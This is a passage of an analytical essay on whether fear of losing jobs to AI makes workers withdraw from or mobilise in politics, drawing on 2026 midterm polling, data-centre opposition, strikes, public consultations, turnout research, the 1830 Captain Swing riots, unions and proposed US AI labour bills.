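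We cannot tell from the outcome of these races whether the advertisements worked. All four Republicans had won by less than four points in 2024, when their party won the national House vote by nearly three. In October 2026 Democrats led by eight points among registered voters in the survey by Kiley and colleagues. A swing of that size would be enough to unseat all four without any advertisements about AI. Even if an advertisement wins votes, it may do so by persuading people who were going to vote anyway, without raising participation. To measure the effect on turnout, the group could have run the advertisements in randomly chosen towns and compared turnout there with turnout elsewhere, much as Huber, Gerber and colleagues did with their letters about gloating politicians.

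Exit polls give more direct evidence of voters' reasons. AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having one built in their community, but these Republicans still voted mainly for their party's candidates. In Ohio, where data centres were a campaign issue, voters who opposed them locally backed the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who beat the Republican senator Jon Husted (CBS News, 2026).

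I would be careful with that "major factor", because voters who already dislike a party will often agree that one more complaint about it matters. Brown also did well among younger voters and people who thought the economy was bad, and many of them were probably the same people who opposed data centres. Exit polls have a more serious limitation for the question of withdrawal, because pollsters interview only people who voted and so miss workers who decided that nobody could stop AI and stayed at home on 3 November.

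### Why people oppose data centres

Data centres gave residents a physical part of AI to oppose, and opposition to them may be the largest popular movement connected with AI in the United States. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 72% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one. Gallup found 71% opposed, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026). The level of opposition depends on the question, though. When Politico asked about a data centre within three miles of people's homes, 41% were opposed, 24% were in favour and about a third took neither side.

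*Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (Mathur and Sharma, 2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 voters had begun to unseat local politicians who supported data centres. Critics of data centres had also done well in the November 2025 elections, although Fortune (2025) noted at the time that no exit polls showed whether people had voted with data centres in mind.

Most of the opponents' reasons have little to do with fear of automation:

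- Electricity. Some people saw their bills rise sharply after a data centre opened nearby.
- Life in the community. Polling in Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) suggests that for many Americans this matters more than the effect on power bills.
- Water and land. Conservative ranchers and farmers have joined left-leaning environmental groups over drought, pollution and shrinking farmland, according to PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*.
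- The environment more broadly. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026), in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, report that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier.

Jobs come up in the debate over data centres too, but mostly in a different sense. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, which found that comments in both parties shifted from mostly positive to significantly negative. One complaint was a lack of jobs, meaning that a huge data centre employs few people. Someone can make that complaint without believing that AI will replace her. Trump has defended data centres as a source of jobs, though the interviewer in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in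 the midterms* remarked that she had heard that argument more often a year before.

Fear of losing work could still add to opposition to data centres. A copywriter who has lost clients to a chatbot cannot vote on whether businesses use chatbots, but she can object to a data centre's water use at a planning hearing. The planning board will take that objection seriously and probably has no power to consider her lost clients, so she might talk about water when her real concern is work. To find out how often this happens, a pollster could ask people about their perceived job risk and a local data centre in the same survey, then check whether fearful workers are more opposed than other workers with the same politics and electricity bill.

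### Strikes over AI

Workers have gone on strike over the threat AI poses to their jobs. American video-game performers in the actors' union SAG-AFTRA stopped work in July 2024, mainly over AI, and returned in June 2025. Their new contract requires studios to get performers' consent before making digital replicas of them.

Content moderators at TikTok's Berlin office went on strike in July 2025. The company planned to close their department of about 150 people and hand the work to AI and outside contractors. Their union, ver.di, asked for severance pay worth three years' wages and a twelve-month extension of the notice period. The moderators had not yet lost their jobs, but they knew their jobs were at risk. Their demands concerned the terms of leaving, so TikTok could have met them and still automated the work.

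In December 2025 the British actors' union, Equity, asked its film and television members whether they would refuse to let producers scan their faces and bodies on set. Three-quarters of eligible members voted, and 99% of them said they would. The ballot was only indicative, so a legal strike would have required another one. Still, it shows that people can respond in large numbers to a threat before most of them have lost work to it, when a union asks them a specific question and an employer could grant what they want.

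Actors and moderators are not typical workers, however, because they had a union and a single employer or group of employers to bargain with. A freelance translator has neither, and no journalist will write about it if she gives up on politics. News of strikes therefore has the opposite fault to data on layoffs and turnout, because it covers the people who mobilised and leaves out those who felt the same fear and did nothing. To learn whether AI makes workers more likely to strike, researchers would also have to count the workplaces where employers introduced AI and nobody walked out.

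### Protests and petitions with other motives

Many people campaign about AI for reasons other than jobs. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind in London, because they feared that the race to build more powerful AI would end in catastrophe. In the same month, bereaved parents told a US Senate subcommittee that chatbots had encouraged their children to kill themselves. A forecast that AI will create more jobs than it destroys would not address either group's concerns.

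People often sign the same petition for different reasons. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence lists human economic obsolescence as a concern alongside the loss of civil liberties, threats to national security and possible extinction. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many people signed because they feared for their jobs.

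## What withdrawal would mean for AI policy

The high turnout in the 2026 midterms rules out a mass retreat from politics, but a smaller one could still matter if it removed the people with most at stake. The argument for worrying about it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who fear losing their jobs to AI take less part in politics than they otherwise would.
2. They want different AI policies from the people who go on taking part.
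3. Governments respond mainly to people who take part.
4. AI policy therefore drifts away from the interests of the people whom AI affects most.

The drift depends on all the premises, so there will be little of it if any one of them barely holds. For example, if fearful workers want much the same rules as everyone else, their withdrawal will have little effect on AI policy. The conclusion also assumes that the people who fear automation are those AI affects most, but the two groups overlap only partly.

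### The arithmetic of a general election

Nobody has measured how much fear of AI changes turnout, so this section relies on estimates of how losing a job changes it. The estimated effect is a rise of two percentage points in Norway and a fall of about two in Britain and seven in the American surveys, though the American figure is probably too large.

Suppose that 30% of adults fear losing their jobs to AI, and that 60% of both the fearful and everyone else would vote if fear had no effect on turnout. Out of 1,000 adults, the 300 fearful ones would then cast 180 votes and the other 700 would cast 420. If fear lowers turnout among the fearful by two percentage points, they cast 174 votes, and their share of all voters falls from 30% to 29.3%. If it lowers their turnout by seven points, they cast 159 votes and their share falls to 27.5%.

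Suppose a candidate wants to make employers negotiate with their staff before replacing them with AI. If 90% of fearful adults and 40% of the rest support this, 55% of all adults do. Among voters, support would be 54.6% after the two-point fall and 53.7% after the seven-point fall. The loss of support equals the gap in support between the two groups multiplied by the fall in the fearful group's share of voters. If that gap were 10 points instead of 50, even the seven-point fall would lower support by a quarter of a point. Changes this small could decide a very close race, but only if many people chose a candidate because of that one proposal.

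### Do fearful workers want something different?

Lutz and Marsh (2007), introducing a collection of studies on turnout, warned against assuming that nonvoters want anything different from voters. Kaplow and Kominers (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, using a mathematical model in which the level of turnout has no bearing on how well voters represent the public under some conditions, while any mismatch is possible under others. Low turnout is therefore weak evidence of bias. Bias arises when people's reasons for not voting are related to what they want from government, as is plausibly the case for those who stay home because they fear losing work to AI.

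However, most American adults think AI is developing too fast, and many of them must feel safe in their jobs, so a general demand to slow down would remain even if everyone who feels insecure in their job withdrew.

People are more likely to differ over particular remedies. Workers who received bad news from Golin and Rauh wanted higher income taxes but were no more likely to plan to retrain. If such workers withdrew, governments might hear mostly from people who think training is enough. The debate could also lose expertise, since heavier users of AI tend to be more afraid.

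### Does policy follow turnout?

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the classic argument in *Unequal Participation* (1997) that low turnout leads to unequal influence, because poorer citizens are the most likely to stay at home.

The best support for his view comes from reforms that greatly changed the electorate, which *Voting Rules, Turnout, and Economic Policies* (Cantoni, Pons and Schäfer, 2024) reviews. Anthony Fowler showed in 2013 that when Australia introduced compulsory voting between 1914 and 1941, more working-class people voted, the Labor Party gained votes and welfare spending rose. In the American South, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished literacy tests and other barriers that had kept Black citizens from registering, and Black residents then received a larger share of public spending. Such effects probably occur because new voters can change who wins and because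 politicians who want re-election look after the groups they expect to vote.

Fear of AI would change turnout far less than those reforms did, and Cantoni and colleagues found hardly any convincing research on the policy effects of small changes. Even a fairly large change can have no visible effect. Hoffman, León and Lombardi's *Compulsory Voting, Turnout, and Government Spending* found that laws that once required people to vote in several Austrian states, with weakly enforced fines, raised turnout by about ten points, but found no evidence that they affected government spending or election results. The people these laws brought to the polls tended to have little interest in politics, little information and no party attachment.

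Yet Klien, Melki and Pickering found that after Austria repealed compulsory voting in parliamentary elections, spending on schools fell in municipalities where older people made up more than 21% of the electorate. So the effect of lower turnout can differ within one country, depending on who stops voting and which budget researchers examine.

Lind (2025), in *The Futile Search for the Effect of Turnout*, thinks that researchers cannot determine what effect turnout has. Turnout does not vary at random, so they look for something that happens to raise or lower it, such as rain on election day or a new fine for not voting. But each of these affects a particular kind of person. A fine, for example, brings in people who would otherwise not have voted, so the resulting estimate describes only how those people vote.

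His objection weakens both sides' evidence on AI. A worker who stops voting because she thinks nobody can control AI may have followed politics for years and hold firm views, so her absence could have a larger effect than that of an indifferent Austrian. But the Australian result came from a large influx of working-class voters a century ago, and it would be a mistake to scale it down to predict what happens when a few accountants stop voting.

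### Where a few people can change the result

Withdrawal could matter more where few people already take part. A fall of two percentage points is a thirtieth of a 60% turnout but a tenth of a 20% turnout, which is plausible for a party primary. The table continues the example of the rule on replacing staff, again with 30% of adults fearful. All the rates are invented.

| Occasion | Others who take part | Fearful people who take part | Fearful share of participants | Participants who support the rule |
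|---|---|---|---|---|
| General election, no withdrawal | 60% | 60% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| General election | 60% | 53% | 27.5% | 53.7% |
| Primary | 20% | 18% | 27.8% | 53.9% |
| Primary | 20% | 13% | 21.8% | 50.9% |
| Consultation | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 17.6% | 48.8% |

If only 150 fearful people in a million stayed silent, a proposal that most adults support would become a minority view in the consultation. Halving participation would be a far larger drop than any estimate for voting, but it is easier to imagine when taking part means reading a draft policy and writing about it. Officials do not simply count comments, though, so a minority with good arguments can still persuade them.

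There is evidence that minor elections attract a less representative group of voters. Cantoni and colleagues cite research on California, where turnout in local elections was on average twice as high when they took place on the same day as national ones. Hispanic voters, people under 40 and people with little wealth also made up more of the electorate in those combined elections. This matters for AI policy because young workers show the clearest signs of harm from AI, and local officials decide where companies can build data centres.

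Some forums for AI policy are already closed to most workers. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Fear is unlikely to have kept workers away from these hearings, since senators had not invited them.

Standards bodies, which write technical rules for products and testing, are similar. Taking part requires expertise and usually an employer willing to pay for the time. Marta the hairdresser would not join a committee on AI testing even if she stayed hopeful. She depends on a union or campaign group to send someone, and it can do that only while people like her keep paying for it. The evidence here is more encouraging, because bad news about automation made the workers in Golin and Rauh's experiment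 more inclined to join a union.

### Who answers consultations

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) is the source for three of the consultations below. The source for the fourth, on the AI Action Plan, is *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

| Consultation | Responses | Largest groups |
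|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI (2023) | 510, of which 447 public | Individuals 36%, firms 24% |
| United States, AI models that anyone can download (2024) | 326 | Individuals 74%, firms 9% |
| Colombia, plan for ethical AI (2024) | 73 | Academics 58%, private sector 25% |
| United States, AI Action Plan (2025) | 10,068 | Individuals 93% |

About one resident in a million responded to the American consultation of 2024. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the three governments advertised its consultation widely or showed convincingly how it had used the answers. With so few responses, a small group could supply a large share of them. Fifty letters from one union branch would have increased Australia's published submissions by more than a tenth.

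The AI Action Plan attracted far more interest, much of it seemingly from people who saw AI as a threat to their livelihoods. About 95% of individuals' submissions concerned copyright, and many of these dealt with the effects on artists. Fewer than 500 covered everything else, including the jobs of clerks and programmers. IFP judged over 90% of individuals' submissions to be very short and to have little substance, and looked for policy ideas mainly in 721 submissions from organisations. Developers of the most advanced AI concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and America's position abroad, and tended to avoid civil rights and evidence of risks. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) also found that companies broadly supported light regulation but disagreed on much else, while civil society groups emphasised accountability and reducing risk.

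*AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the White House's July 2025 AI plan with the public comments. The plan included training for workers, which Amazon and Google had wanted, and more energy for data centres. It did not mention copyright, the subject of nearly all the individual comments, and it contained no new privacy law or general safeguards for high-risk uses, which many organisations had requested. It also made the issue of "woke AI" a priority, though few organisations had raised it. The administration seems to have followed its own views more than anyone's comments, so it might have written much the same plan even if no worried artists had commented.

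When the UK government consulted the public on AI and copyright, it wanted to let AI companies train their models on copyrighted works unless the owners objected. The consultation received more than 11,500 responses between December 2024 and February 2025, according to the government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). Among people who used the online form, 88% wanted AI companies to need a licence in all cases, and only 3% chose the government's option. Just under a third of all responses followed templates that campaigning organisations had circulated.

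In March 2026 the government announced that it was no longer pursuing the exception, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *Oxford IP researchers cited in UK government report on copyright*. It did not propose stronger licensing rules, and Burroughs notes in *AI and copyright law UK* that it recommended no immediate change in the law. The respondents appear to have helped block the exception, but they did not get the licensing rules they wanted.

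Most respondents from the technology sector favoured a copyright exception for AI training. If writers, musicians and illustrators had not taken part, officials would have heard mainly from people who agreed with them. The British case therefore supports the premise that governments respond to people who take part, but it counts against the premise that threatened workers withdraw. Creators had advantages that most office workers lack, including a specific proposal to reject and organisations that wrote template letters.

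### Money does not stay at home

Companies and wealthy donors keep their influence when voters lose interest. Aaronson and Moreno point out that large technology firms have resisted digital taxes and AI regulation in many countries. Curi reports that in the 2026 midterms the rival groups Leading the Future and Public First together spent at least $50 million in nearly 50 races, or roughly a million dollars a race. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, gave more than $400 million and was by far the biggest donor in the midterms, but he had many political aims besides AI, so not all of that should be counted as AI money.

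Supporters of stricter AI rules can also buy political attention. The Guardrails Alliance, for example, ran advertisements against both Republicans and Democrats over their positions on AI. But these groups choose their own priorities, and a donor who worries about dangerous AI systems may not care much about severance pay for call-centre workers. If those workers stopped voting, candidates would have less reason to raise the issue.

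### When AI helps to run the discussion

Organisers of citizens' assemblies and online consultations could use AI to summarise arguments, check facts and moderate discussions, which would make it cheaper to involve thousands of people. Using AI might also put off the people most worried about it.

In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks involved in running deliberative discussions (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). Each person read six descriptions, with three tasks randomly assigned to AI and three to human organisers. People were less interested in taking part when AI did the work, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. The drop was larger among those who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in it.

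The experiment recorded only stated interest, and its questions about risk covered security, elections and threats to human survival as well as the economy, so they only loosely measure fear for one's job. Still, if people who distrust AI decline to join an AI-run assembly on AI policy, the assembly will lean towards people who like the technology. Balancing it by age and education would not correct this, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the divide does not follow those lines. Organisers would have to ask people about AI before selecting them, or use human moderators. The British government avoided the problem in its copyright consultation by promising that people would read every response without AI, and about 80 officials did so.

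### Could withdrawal feed on itself?

Chugunova and colleagues warn that automation could start a lasting loop. Applied to AI, it would run from fear to lower participation, then to less attention from parties, weaker protection for workers and more fear. The evidence for each link is uneven:

- Fear may reduce participation. The county data on robots and the experiments by Granulo and colleagues point that way, but the petition experiment does not, and nobody has linked workers' fears to their later voting records.
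- Parties may neglect people who take part less. Campaigns bought fewer advertisements in robot-exposed regions, but perhaps for other reasons.
- Neglect may lead to weaker protection. The evidence comes mainly from reforms that added large groups of voters, and it is thin for small losses.
- Weaker protection may increase fear. This is plausible, since a worker with good unemployment benefits has less to lose, but none of the studies of automation and turnout tested it.

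Even if fear lowers turnout and the resulting neglect causes more fear, the decline can level off. Suppose fear lowers turnout among worried workers by two points, and the neglect that follows frightens them enough to lower it by another 0.4 points. If each further drop is also a fifth the size of the one before, the total fall approaches 2.5 points. Turnout would keep collapsing only if each drop were at least as large as the last.

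Weaker protection could also break the loop by giving workers a grievance and opposition candidates a reason to seek their votes. Robots do not appear to have caused a spiral of withdrawal either, since presidential turnout in the counties most exposed to them rose almost as much as in the average county between 2000 and 2016.

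## What mobilisation would mean for AI policy

If fear of automation draws people into politics, its effect on AI policy depends on what they ask for and who organises them. Office workers who demand a say before their employer replaces them with software put pressure on the companies that make and use AI. If the same workers blame immigrants for their insecurity, those companies can ignore them.

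### What people who expect harm ask for

Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) studied what people think AI does to the economy and which policies they want as a result in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They surveyed 3,025 Americans and 3,031 Canadians through the polling firm YouGov in November 2023 and analysed the 5,027 complete responses. Participants watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company that was adopting generative AI. They then predicted how this would affect the company's profits, the demand for its products, the quality and price of those products, the number, skills and wages of its workers, and inequality among them.

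The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. They had to choose the number of groups themselves and settled on four because adding more improved the fit only slightly.

| Group | Share | What they expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | It replaces workers' skills, lowers wages and hiring, and makes products worse and dearer. Only companies gain. |
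| Complementers | 33.5% | It makes workers better at their jobs and improves products, though prices rise and hiring falls. |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know. |
| Skeptics | 12% | It makes little difference to anything. |

Participants could choose up to three of ten policies. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular overall. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to choose taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining, and also trade restrictions. A Substituter who picked an AI tax, regulation and lower immigration had no choices left for retraining, so the survey shows people's priorities but gives little evidence of which policies they oppose.

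Substituters in the United States were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. In Canada they were more likely to have voted in 2021 for the New Democratic Party, which is left-wing and close to the unions. Beliefs about ChatGPT cannot have caused these votes, which were cast before it existed. Still, the pattern suggests that people who expect AI to harm workers do not naturally side with either the left or the right. The pattern may have changed since 2023, because Trump has allied himself with the large AI companies. The survey measured societal concern and did not ask whether people feared for their own jobs or took part in politics.

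According to *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution, the left and the populist right, and more supportive of the mainstream right, possibly because they expect AI to raise their earnings on balance. Workers exposed to robots, by contrast, leaned towards the radical right. If office workers exposed to AI became more active in politics, they might press for lower taxes instead of protection. But this finding describes the average exposed worker, and those who fear for their jobs may want the opposite, as the demand for higher taxes in Golin and Rauh's experiment suggests.

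### Blaming trade or immigrants

Borwein and colleagues cite several studies of people blaming trade or immigration for losses that technology caused. In one, Nicole Wu used a large 2016 American election survey and found that workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want limits on immigration, although neither policy would have slowed automation.

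Experiments have produced different results on how easily people make this mistake. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik (2020) described layoffs with various causes, including new technology and bad management, and asked people to choose between no government action, financial help and protection from imports. Reading about layoffs generally made people want more action, mostly trade protection, although demand for protection was strongest when trade was the cause. In the experiment by Chugunova and colleagues, only 4% of those who read that technology had caused the layoffs wanted to restrict imports.

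The options each study offered may explain the difference. Chugunova and colleagues let people choose to tax or regulate labour-saving technology, and Di Tella and Rodrik did not. Someone who wants to save jobs may settle for trade protection when nobody offers a remedy aimed at technology, and voters face the same restriction when no candidate proposes one. Offering such a remedy does not end support for misdirected ones, though. Substituters supported taxing and regulating AI more than Complementers did, but they also gave more support to reducing immigration.

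Politicians can also blame job losses on the wrong cause. At a metal-recycling plant in Monessen, Pennsylvania, in June 2016, Trump blamed globalisation for the region's lost jobs. *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) found that he visited places with more robots more often near the end of that campaign. Places with one standard deviation higher exposure to robots got about 0.8 more visits from him in October, a borderline result, and 0.45 more in November. Hillary Clinton's visits showed no such pattern. Over the whole campaign from July, the difference in Trump's visits was not statistically significant. The paper also does not adjust for how close the race was in each state. Some states with many robots, such as Michigan, had very close races, so Trump may have gone there for that reason.

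Borwein and colleagues think politicians will find AI easier to campaign against directly than earlier automation, because it threatens more people and because parties have seen how the backlash against trade helped populists. They also think Republicans could go back to blaming immigrants, since the party's leaders support the AI companies while many of its voters see AI as a threat.

### The Captain Swing riots

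In 1830, English farm labourers mobilised mostly against the threshing machines that were displacing them, though some also threatened Irish migrant workers. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a rural labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Between August and the end of the year, labourers burned farmhouses and haystacks, extorted money and attacked 514 threshing machines. Many landowners and farmers received threatening letters signed with the name of an imaginary avenger, Captain Swing.

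Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched almost 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines. They added machines listed in agricultural surveys and compared these data with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

Farmers who feared riots may have avoided buying threshing machines, which would hide part of the machines' effect on unrest. So Caprettini and Voth used soil type as an instrument for machine adoption. Only wheat was worth threshing with the early machines, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had about as much unrest as others before the machines spread, but they had fewer riots afterwards.

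This method implies that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, which seems far too many when the average parish had 0.3. The count of machines is probably too low. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the newspaper advertisements. If the sources include roughly one machine in nine, each machine led to closer to 0.7 more riots, which is still a large effect.

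The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town as in the rest, probably because labourers there could leave for jobs in the town. If AI affected many office occupations at once, workers would have fewer other jobs to move to and more reason to organise.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death, though the authorities commuted most of the sentences. The riots may still have helped change the British constitution. At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830, and the Whig party wanted to extend the vote to more property owners. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) compares the elections of 1830 and 1831 in 244 constituencies, because most of the riots happened between the two. The average share of seats won by supporters of reform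 rose from 43% to 57%. Riots within ten kilometres explain about half of that rise in the simplest estimates and all of it in others. Aidt and Franck think the violence persuaded voters that limited reform was safer than the risk of revolution. Parliament passed the Great Reform Act in 1832.

The riots had less effect on politicians already in Parliament. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, a later study of how MPs voted on the reform bill in March 1831, found that violent unrest had some influence on them in urban areas but none in rural ones. Peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important.

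The labourers gained very little from the new laws. The Reform Act roughly doubled the electorate but did not give labourers the vote. According to The Peel Web's *Report of the Poor Law Commissioners on the agricultural disturbances of 1830*, the Poor Law Commissioners examined the riots as part of the work that led to a new Poor Law in 1834. That law made it harder for the poor to get help outside a workhouse. The labourers may have had more success against the machines. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in areas with riots, though the published article's conclusions leave this out.

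Aidt and Franck stress that the riots were not an organised movement with clear political aims, and that farm labourers had no union. The labourers could frighten lawmakers, but others decided how to respond.

### Who organises worried workers

Workers today can vote, but they still need someone to turn a shared fear into a specific demand. Unions do much of this. Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, reviews research showing that unions inform members and nonmembers about politics, help them register to vote, get them to the polls and pool their money for campaign donations. Politicians who need those votes and donations have a reason to listen.

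Automation may weaken unions at the moment workers need them most. Balcázar compared US congressional districts between 2004 and 2014, using European robot adoption as an instrument, much as Chugunova and colleagues did for turnout. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers had three effects in a district:

- Unions lost about 700 members, or 2.6%.
- Workers' campaign contributions fell by 3.6%.
- The district's member of Congress became 1.3 points less likely to vote as the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wanted. (The paper's abstract puts this at two points.)

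Declining union membership seems to explain the effect on votes in Congress better than layoffs do. The effect persisted when Balcázar held employment constant and disappeared when he held union membership constant. He thinks robots make skilled workers more productive, so they gain less from bargaining alongside less skilled colleagues and lose more by going on strike. The effects were indeed larger in districts with more educated workers. But the share of workers in unions fell by only 0.07 percentage points, which seems too little to change how a member of Congress votes, so this explanation remains uncertain.

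AI could also weaken unions if it raises the pay of skilled staff, as exposed workers in Western Europe expect. If it frightens those staff, unions may grow, since Golin and Rauh found that bad news about automation made workers more inclined to join. Balcázar found that robots had no effect on unions in the public sector, where they can do little of the work. Language models can do a good deal of government paperwork, so public-sector unions may be more vulnerable to AI than they were to robots.

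Most American workers have no union to join. Parties, churches and campaign groups could organise them, but groups that depend on a few wealthy donors will choose their own priorities, as they did in the 2026 midterms.

### What politicians offer

Members of Congress have responded to fears of AI layoffs with a series of bills, many of them focused on training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The main proposals range from collecting data to banning the most powerful systems.

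- Reporting. The Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley want large firms and government agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they lay off because of AI, and the department would publish the results, according to Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Another bipartisan bill, which Sen. Jim Banks (2026) publicised in July, would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.
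- Unemployment benefits. Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would cover more kinds of workers and set national minimum standards. Benefits could last 52 weeks, instead of the current 26 at most, when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).
- Taxes that pay for help. Mark Kelly would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*. Brian Schatz planned a tax on AI companies' revenues to pay for retraining with a living stipend, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026).
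- Taxes that pay for jobs. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax on large AI companies that would fund public jobs in housing, infrastructure and care. The rate would rise with unemployment.
- A pause on data centres. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop building AI data centres until the law ensures that AI is safe, that workers share in the gains and that electricity prices don't rise, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.
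- A ban. In September 2026 Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The reporting bills could reduce misdirected blame by showing which layoffs AI caused, but only if employers tell the truth. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. One state's labour department said that no employer had given AI as a reason on its layoff notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive*. Companies may keep quiet to avoid a public backlash, or exaggerate AI's role to convince shareholders that the company's investment in AI is paying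 off.

Wyden's longer benefits would do little for people who lose their jobs to AI while the rest of the economy is healthy, because unemployment would first have to rise from 4.0% to 8.5%, or by more than seven million people. His minimum standards and wider coverage would help them sooner. GovAI also questions whether training schemes could expand fast enough if AI replaced workers quickly.

Casar's tax is the job proposal most likely to affect employers' decisions. Companies would pay on the value of the tokens (the fragments of text that AI models process) they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The tax would make AI more expensive to use, and Casar says this would help offset a tax advantage companies get from automating jobs. A company that runs a freely available model to cut its workforce costs would also have to pay.

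The sponsors of the superintelligence bill argue that humans could lose control of AI, and Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not mention jobs. But the bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Such a system could also replace a great many office workers, so workers who care only about their jobs have a reason to support the ban.

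*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the ban faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed, and Trump can veto it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he was still describing AI as a race that America must win. Republicans have joined Democrats on the reporting bills, while all the sponsors of the taxes and bans described above caucus with the Democrats. A reporting law therefore seems the most likely early result of public pressure, and it would restrict companies the least.

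### When pressure becomes oversight

Mobilised workers could put pressure on AI policymakers that would otherwise be absent. British writers and artists did this when they helped to block a copyright exception for AI training.

Job fears could crowd out other concerns about AI. If a bank planned to replace 500 call-centre workers with a chatbot and the workers campaigned against it, the government could cut immigration, pay for retraining or require the bank to negotiate with its staff before installing the software. Only the last would give anyone outside the bank's management a say in how it uses AI. Even then, the talks would probably be about redundancies, and might not cover whether the chatbot gives customers bad advice or what it does with their data. The bank could avoid those questions by offering a generous settlement.

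Politicians who take up AI because of jobs can go on to address other problems with it. Casar sponsors both the AI tax and the superintelligence ban, and the data-centre bill combines safety, workers' incomes and electricity prices. But nobody has measured how often attention to jobs displaces attention to other problems.

Misdirected blame is a more serious problem than narrow demands about jobs, which at least concern how companies use AI, because it can produce laws that don't regulate AI companies at all. If workers afraid of automation helped pass an anti-immigration law, turnout studies would count their votes as mobilisation, but the law would contribute nothing to democratic oversight of AI.

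Public pressure becomes oversight when it leads to decisions about how companies develop or use AI, and when citizens can question and replace the people who make those decisions. The Swing labourers, who destroyed machines but had no vote, met neither condition. A reporting law would give citizens information but no power to refuse anything. The department that Sanders and Casar propose could refuse to approve an AI system, but its advisory board would consist of AI experts. Sanders and Casar's summary mentions no seats reserved for workers and no public hearings.

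Voters could still influence the department through Congress and the president, but that influence would be weakest between elections, when the department would settle most of the details and companies would still be paying people to track them. Reserving seats for worker representatives, or requiring the department to publish draft rules and answer comments on them, would let people who joined a campaign out of fear keep some influence after it ended.
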